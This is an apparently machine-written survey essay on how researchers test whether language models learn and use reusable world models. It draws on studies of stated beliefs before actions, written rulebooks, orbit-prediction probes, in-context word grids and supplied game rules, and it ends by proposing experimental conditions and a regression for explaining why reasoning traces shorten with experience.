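The gap between knowing a rule and using it is easier to measure when a model has to state its beliefs before every action. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap this way in three models that take images as input. In one task, an object lies under one of four cups, and the model can lift a cup or say where the object is. Before each action, it lists the answers it still considers possible.

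The simulator computes exactly what the evidence allows. If the object is equally likely to be under any of four cups, and cups 1 and 3 are ruled out, cups 2 and 4 each have a probability of one half. A model that writes "cups 2, 4" and then answers "cup 4" is guessing, even if the answer is right. The models were prompted to answer only when the evidence was sufficient.

When the evidence was insufficient and the line stating the models' beliefs still named several possible answers, they guessed on 3% to 68% of turns. In one set of games, the models gave 64% to 97% of their answers too early, whether or not they wrote such a line.

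Sin and colleagues then trained the models with a reward that compared each action with what the exact probabilities recommended. A guess received the same penalty whether or not it was correct, and the reward did not depend on the belief line. After training, the models answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where they stated that they were uncertain. The share of episodes in which they answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12% and from 36% to 74% on the three sets of tasks.

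Training mainly made the models more likely to act on what they wrote. Their stated beliefs did not become consistently more accurate, and the models gathered about as much evidence per step as before. A model can therefore get much better at making decisions that follow from its stated beliefs without those beliefs becoming more accurate.

The model may have listed two cups as a formality while its hidden activity already favoured one, in which case the written line was never its real belief. The experiment can't exclude this, and tests of faithfulness address it more directly. Still, Sin and colleagues report that when the models did commit to an answer, they gave the one their line named. Before training, the lines seem to have influenced the models' choice of answer more than its timing.

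### Written rulebooks

Some researchers have the model use its stated rules to choose moves. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes an agent that starts with an empty rulebook and revises it as it plays. During a game, the agent uses the rulebook to predict the result of each possible action and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. It also keeps a separate playbook of strategic advice. The agent runs on a small Qwen model, which is rewarded only for winning.

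The model that wrote rules reached a success rate of 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling through. In Minesweeper, a version that never wrote rules hardly improved. This comparison is better evidence that stated rules matter than a correct sentence in an ordinary trace, because it shows the effect of removing the rules.

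Wang and colleagues also compare the agent's 54% in Minesweeper with 26% for a model that received the true rules. That comparison doesn't show that the agent's own rules were better, because reinforcement learning changed the agent's weights as it played, while the model with the true rules had no such training. All three games are also well known, so the agent may have recalled some of the rules from its original training rather than discovering them through play.

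A rulebook can also preserve mistakes, such as the ban on fusing gems. Li and colleagues suggest that complete records of past games are safer, because the model can return to the original evidence when a conclusion proves wrong. Their results only partly support this. Kimi K3 scored better with complete records than with any method that summarised experience, but with Opus 5, EvoTest had a higher average best score (66.1) than complete records (60.9).

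Rules written as code are easier to check than rules written as sentences. ARC Prize reports a separate test in which GPT-6 Astra could run its own programs while playing ARC-AGI-3. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program for navigation, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. A program that predicts where a guard will be on the next turn can be checked against the guard's actual position, whereas a sentence such as "guards are dangerous" is compatible with almost any outcome.

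### Correct rules and missing rules

A correct rule in a trace shows that the model could work out the rule from what it had seen or already knew it. Invented games make prior knowledge unlikely. The evidence is stronger if the rule is specific and appears before the event it predicts, since a win is easy to explain afterwards. But the rule may not have influenced the next move, and the model may drop it later, as Opus 4.7 did with the moving mirror.

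The absence of a rule from a trace is much weaker evidence. ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as compact symbolic models of each game, but the examples it prints mostly record positions, controls and plans. Someone who looked for general rules only in those examples might have concluded that Astra had learned few. Yet with its private reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize couldn't read that reasoning, which may have contained the missing rules. Astra also scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, so it may not have needed to write out much reasoning.

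Even a complete trace leaves out what the model already assumes. For example, one of DeepSeek V3.2's short traces in ZELDA gave two positions and a move, but not which object was the player or what the controls did. The model had worked those out many moves earlier, and the short trace makes sense only if the model was still relying on them.

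## Tests for a reusable model of a domain

When a player produces a short trace like V3.2's in ZELDA, it may be using rules it has already learned or only repeating a route, and neither requires stating the rules. A researcher has to change the task to tell the two apart.

A world model is reusable if it helps with tasks other than the one in which it formed. A good test therefore sets a new task that depends on the same rules but cannot be solved by a memorised answer or a simple trick. The hardest part of designing such a test has been ruling out the tricks.

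### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test of this kind for models that learn in their weights. They call it an inductive bias probe, because an inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. Their simplest domain is a line of five positions. A sequence such as R, R, L records moves to the right and left from position 1, and the model first learns to predict the next move. The probe then has four steps:

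1. Give each position a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 sequences, each paired with the label of the position where it ends.
3. Have the copy predict labels for new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 99 more random labellings, and compare the predictions across all 100 copies.

The sequences R and R, R, L both end at position 2, so a model that keeps track of position should always give them the same label. Sequences that end at different positions should get different labels about half the time, because the labels are random. If $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ are the predicted labels for two sequences, the two scores are

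$$R = P(\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j \mid \text{same position}) \qquad D = 1 - P(\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j \mid \text{different positions})$$

Both $R$ and $D$ are needed, because a model that always answers 1 gets a perfect $R$ and a $D$ of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer whose top prediction was always a legal move scored only 0.48 on $R$ and 0.68 on $D$. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running state from step to step, scored 0.78 on $R$ and 0.92 on $D$.

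In their best-known result, a transformer trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces in our own solar system, its predictions were poor.

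They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. A simple comparison method given the true masses and distances led to Newton's law every time, so the data were sufficient to recover it.

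These formulas shouldn't be taken as laws the model had learned, because a program that searches for formulas always returns something, and given poor predictions it returns an arbitrary fit to the errors. The solid finding is that a model can predict orbits very accurately and still fail at a closely related task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were close together and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. When their transformer was given 100 past positions, its hidden activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, and when it was given only two, the reverse was true.

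The version with the longer history also predicted orbits better. A model given a long stretch of an orbit can continue the curve, so it has little need to work out the forces. Similarly, a reasoning model with the full transcript of a game may have little need to learn why something happened, because it can look up what happened last time. Liu and colleagues read these quantities from hidden activity but didn't test whether the model could use the force for anything new.

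A model that doesn't learn a whole domain may still learn the parts its task requires. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board in the game Othello from a list of moves, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with the same legal moves as the real one. It had apparently kept about as much of the board as it needed to predict moves. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.7 learned just enough about ka59 to win its first level.

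A model that scores poorly on the probe may still transfer some of what it learned. On Othello, the transformer trained to predict moves scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. But when both were trained to identify which colour had more pieces on the board, the first reached 95.6% accuracy and the second 75.4%, so the original training evidently helped with the new task.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. A model that recognised the inverse-square law would need only one known value, because the masses don't change within a solar system. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models can presumably recite Newton's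 law, so they either didn't recognise that it applied or didn't carry out the calculation.

### Words on a hidden grid

Reasoning models that play games learn in context, so a test for them should put the new structure in the prompt. In February 2026, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, introduced a task of this kind, which they call adaptive world modelling. They place unrelated words on a hidden grid, which might look like this (the words here are made up):

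```
lamp     river    coat     moon
fork     brick    piano    leaf
candle   train    soup     glove
ladder   wheat    drum     mirror
```

The model receives a random walk through a grid of words, but not the grid itself. The walk moves one cell at a time (lamp, river, brick, fork, candle, train, soup, drum, and so on), often for hundreds of words. The model then receives six examples of a rule: lamp leads to candle, river to train, moon to glove, fork to ladder, brick to wheat, and piano to drum. Its task is to name the word that leaf leads to.

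Every example goes two cells down, so the answer is mirror. The model can't copy the answer from the walk, because leaf and mirror are never next to each other there. It has to work out the layout from the walk, find the rule in the examples, and apply the rule to a new word.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) point out a shortcut. The six examples use 12 of the 16 words, and leaf is a thirteenth. No word repeats in the examples, so a model could rule out all 13 and guess among coat, soup and mirror. It would be right a third of the time without knowing anything about the grid. In this case all three remaining words are two steps from leaf, so knowing the distances wouldn't help, and a model would have to know the direction to do better than guessing.

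Lepori and colleagues first checked whether the hidden activity of four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo 2, came to reflect the grid. They used two measures. Let $h_i$ be the average activity for word $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The normalised Dirichlet energy is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}$$

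It is low when neighbouring words have similar activity. The other measure, distance correlation, is the correlation between the distance $\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$ and the number of steps between the two words on the grid. It is high when words far apart on the grid are also far apart in the model's activity.

For example, take four words in a row and suppose the model's activity places them at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. The squared distances between neighbours add up to 3, and those between all six pairs add up to 20, so the energy is 0.15. The distance correlation is 1. If the activity places the same words at 2, 0, 3 and 1, the energy rises to 0.85 and the correlation drops to −0.8.

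As the walk got longer, the energy generally fell and the correlation rose, so the models encoded the grid, but they rarely used it. On the 4-by-4 grid they got about 40% of the questions right, not much better than the 33% available by elimination. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models got more than 75% right, so most of the difficulty wasn't in finding the rule.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations were largely inert in this context, meaning they had little causal effect on the answers. A simpler experiment shows how easily this can happen. The open models reliably continued the walk with a neighbouring word when it was part of their own unfinished answer. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message, even though only a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The two measures were about equally good in both cases.

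The geometry may also reflect only which words occur together, rather than a map, because neighbouring words follow each other in the text of the walk. An experiment in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) counts against this. Each cell of a hidden 4-by-4 grid had four words, and the walk showed one of them at random. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring cells out of the walk, but the model still treated those pairs as likely, so it had learned something about cells as well as words. However, the representation formed while the model was predicting the next word, so this result doesn't show that the model could use it for another task.

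### Reasoning models on the grid

A model might make up for an inert representation by working out the layout in its written reasoning. Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 with walks of 1,500 words. Some of the models did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids.

Both Gemini models reached ceiling when the prompt gave the layout, so finding the rule wasn't the obstacle here either. When the researchers asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. This was a lenient test because they didn't have to say where any word was. Hints about the grid's size and the nature of the rule improved accuracy without making it perfect. The models apparently had trouble building a map they could use.

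Restricting the reasoning traces had inconsistent effects. Limiting Gemini Pro to 128 reasoning tokens, the lowest setting available, often hurt its performance. Flash could run without reasoning, and its accuracy sometimes rose substantially when it did. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without a trace Flash had to rely on its hidden activity, which may have held a better map than its written reasoning did. If so, a long trace can reduce the accuracy of a model that has learned the domain's structure.

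Newer models do much better with a different prompt. Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 solved demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration used different words on the grid and had its own walk, examples and answer, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one to the next. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1 Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with reasoning turned off and answers limited to 16 tokens. A model can therefore use a map it has just learned in context without writing a reasoning trace.

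Part of the improvement came from elimination. Three small Qwen3 models did nearly as well when the researchers shuffled the walk in the final question, which destroys the information about neighbours. GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus did clearly worse with the shuffled walk, so they had been using its order.

The demonstrations seem to have changed how the models used the grid, not how well they encoded it. In the Qwen3 models, a probe could read the layout equally well with any number of demonstrations. The researchers then erased either the part of the hidden activity that encoded the grid or a random part of the same size. Erasing the grid encoding lowered the probability of the right answer more, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations.

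A model may not use a representation with one prompt but use it with another. In a game, a model that plays several levels with the same rules gets something like a series of demonstrations, so on the third level it may start to use a representation it already had on the first. A single failed transfer test early in the game would then underestimate what the model has learned.

### Supplying the true rules

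A player can lose because it hasn't discovered the rules or because it can't carry out a plan that follows from them. Telling the player the rules is the simplest way to separate these causes. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) did this with 70 handmade text games whose rules and goals are otherwise hidden. In one game, the player knows how to build a bridge, but the bridge is too short to cross a triple barrier. The player can find out by experimenting that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length.

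Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without the rules and 69 with them. The rules described how each game worked and what counted as winning, but gave no strategies or moves. In the one game it still lost, Gemini completed seven of the eight levels with the rules and two without them. Playing by known rules was clearly not its main difficulty. The comparison may slightly exaggerate how much of the difficulty lies in discovering the rules, because the player can also learn which facts matter from a description written by the game's designers.

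Newer models can also discover how a game works. Claude Opus 5 won 50 games without being given the rules, and at least one person won each game on a first attempt.

The same comparison could test whether a model writes long early traces because it is trying to discover the rules. If so, supplying the rules should shorten its traces from the first move. Battleday and colleagues don't report reasoning tokens, but they do report a similar drop in experimentation. Many of the games have a sandbox where players can experiment freely, and Gemini almost stopped using it once it had the rules.

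On other tasks, models fail even when they are given every rule. In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a grid of about 250 cells, exact rules and a list of events, such as moving an object or reflecting a region, and asked for the final grid. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. As in the Tower of Hanoi, small errors could accumulate to cause this decline, since a failure rate of about 3% per event would be enough. Levels in a transfer test should therefore be short enough that a player who has been told the rules can win them.

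### New questions about the same rules

Researchers can also keep the rules and ask a different kind of question. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described 121 two-player board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe, to models and people. They asked both groups to judge how each game would turn out between reasonable players and how much fun it would be, rather than to play it. Memorising an opening doesn't help someone judge whether a game favours the first player.

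The researchers could estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games. The table shows how much of the variation in these results each group of judgements accounted for.

| Who judged | $R^2$ with perfect play |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.43 |
| o1 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.62 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |

The stronger reasoning models could evidently draw new conclusions from rules they had just read. GPT-5 came closest to perfect play, but o3 matched people's judgements better, so the right standard depends on whether a researcher wants a rational player or a humanlike one. This study tests only whether models can use rules, since the description supplied them. To test whether a model can also discover rules, a researcher could let it play a game without instructions and then ask it whether a new level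 can be won.

Collins and colleagues also counted reasoning tokens, and their results are evidence against the idea that long traces indicate novelty. They measured a game's novelty by the number of features that set it apart from ordinary tic-tac-toe, such as a larger board or a different way to win, and found no measurable relationship between this number and token counts. Token counts were also not strongly related to how close a judgement was to perfect play. Models generally wrote much less when judging how fun a game was than when judging its likely result, although fun is the vaguer question.

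The measure of novelty is crude, however. A game can differ from tic-tac-toe in three ways and still be easy to judge because one side obviously wins. McCoy and colleagues found longer traces on the rarer versions of some tasks when they kept the steps nearly the same, so novelty may affect length only when difficulty doesn't vary much. A test for games should therefore measure novelty and difficulty separately.

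### A combined test for one game

Several changes to the task could together distinguish the explanations for a shrinking trace, though no single change distinguishes them all. Suppose a model plays a game with keys and doors, and its traces average 2,000 tokens per move on the first level and 400 on the fifth. This example and all the numbers in the rest of this section are invented.

The researcher saves the conversation after the fifth level and starts each of the following conditions from a separate copy, so that nothing learned in one affects another. For reference, the researcher first runs two fresh sessions on the fifth level. One starts without the rules and gives a beginner's results, say 2,000 tokens per move and wins in 30% of attempts. The other has the true rules in the prompt, so it has no rules left to discover, and might use 500 tokens per move and win 90% of attempts. If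 the session with the rules also lost most of its attempts, the level would be too hard to play well even with the rules known, and therefore useless for the test.

The first change is a new layout with the old rules. It should need about as many moves as the fifth level, and the old route should fail on it. A player with a reusable model has to plan a new route but doesn't have to rediscover what keys do, so it should still win, with slightly longer traces.

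Next, the researcher restores the old layout and changes one rule without telling the player, such as making the key break after one use. The change has to affect the old winning route, or a copied plan would still succeed. A player that predicts what its moves will do should write a long trace just after the surprise and then adjust. A player that is copying makes no prediction for the change to contradict, although it may eventually notice that it isn't winning.

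Renaming the objects tests whether the player's knowledge is tied to particular words. If the orange key is now called blue, a player with a reusable model should work out the new names and then play as before. A memorised series of moves would still work on the old layout, so this condition needs a new layout too.

To test where the knowledge is, a researcher can remove the earlier reasoning from the conversation and keep the moves and their results. A player that can rebuild the rules from the moves and results should write somewhat more and still win. A player that relied on its earlier reasoning may go back to writing 2,000 tokens, though the rules in that reasoning could still have been reusable. Removing the reasoning also shortens the conversation, so the researcher should fill the gap with irrelevant text.

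The last condition is a fresh session on the fifth level that begins with irrelevant text as long as the whole saved conversation. The model knows nothing about the game, so any shortening of its chain of thought must come from the added text. Rodionov and colleagues found that this effect can be considerable. Wins should be tracked here too, because extra tokens can help some models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), meaningless filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on one task from 45.8% to 57.0%. Ordinary prose may not have this effect, but a small rise in wins after irrelevant text wouldn't be a sign of learning.

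The table gives each explanation's predictions for the average tokens per move and the share of attempts won. In the last column, the player has learned nothing and writes less only because the conversation is long.

| Condition | Reusable model | Copied plan | Context-induced shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth level again, unchanged | 400 tokens, 90% won | 400 tokens, 90% won | 400 tokens, 30% won |
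| New layout, old rules | 700 tokens, 85% won | 1,800 tokens, 30% won | 400 tokens, 30% won |
| Old layout, one changed rule | 400 tokens, with a jump to 1,500 after the surprise, 75% won | 400 tokens until the plan fails, 20% won | 400 tokens, 30% won |
| New layout, renamed objects | 1,000 tokens at first, then 700, 80% won | 1,800 tokens, 30% won | 400 tokens, 30% won |
| Old layout, earlier reasoning removed | 800 tokens, 85% won | 400 tokens, 90% won | 400 tokens, 30% won |
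| Fresh session after irrelevant text | 2,000 tokens, 30% won | 2,000 tokens, 30% won | 400 tokens, 30% won |

Interpreting this table requires both length and success. On a new layout, for example, a copying player might keep trying the old route and never write more than 400 tokens. Its traces would look like those of a player affected only by context, and would be shorter than those of a player that understood the game. The test also needs many sessions per condition because trace length varies so much.

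Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose traces average 1,200 tokens after irrelevant text. Context would then account for 800 tokens of the 1,600-token drop, and copying or learning would have to account for the other 800. If the player also wins on new layouts with traces of 700 tokens, it has probably learned rules, and the long conversation has also shortened its traces.

### Estimating the separate effects

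A regression can use all the moves at once and estimate how much each factor contributes. For move $t$ in session $s$, let $L$ be the trace length in tokens. The model is

$$\ln L_{st} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_{st} + \beta_2 N_{st} + \beta_3 D_{st} + \beta_4 \ln C_{st} + \beta_5 W_{st} + u_s + \varepsilon_{st}$$

Exposure, $E$, is the number of levels of this game the player has already won. Novelty, $N$, is 1 just after the player meets a new object or a changed rule, and 0 otherwise. Difficulty, $D$, is the amount of search a standard planning program needs from the current position, given the true rules. $C$ is the number of tokens in the model's input. $W$ is 1 if the move is correct, meaning it keeps the player on a reasonably short path to a win. The term $u_s$ accounts for some sessions being wordier than others throughout, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is the remaining variation.

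The logarithm expresses effects as percentage changes, which suits trace lengths because a change of 300 tokens means much more at 400 tokens than at 2,000. Suppose $\beta_1$ is −0.2 and $\beta_4$ is −0.25. Over the first four wins, exposure multiplies the length by $e^{-0.2 \times 4} \approx 0.45$. If the input grows from 1,000 to 25,000 tokens over the same wins, context also multiplies the length by $25^{-0.25} \approx 0.45$. Together they reduce 2,000 tokens to about 400, and each accounts for about half of the decline on the logarithmic scale.

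Ordinary play can't provide these estimates because exposure and context length increase together, so a regression could attribute the decline to either one. The fresh sessions with irrelevant text separate the two by combining a long context with no exposure. An extra condition that removes the old reasoning without filling the gap would combine exposure with a short context.

A reusable model and a copied plan both make traces shorter with experience, so even a reliable negative $\beta_1$ wouldn't distinguish them. To do that, the researcher can estimate $\beta_1$ from new layouts only, where the old route fails. If experience still shortens the traces there, and the player wins, copying the route can't explain the shortening.

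Controlling for correctness can hide or distort the effect of exposure, because correctness is partly a result of the other factors. A player who has learned the rules makes more correct moves, and a longer trace may itself lead to a better move. It is safer to fit the regression with and without $W$, and to fit a second one that uses exposure, difficulty and context length to predict whether the player wins the level. The second regression helps show whether experience made wins more likely or only shortened the traces.
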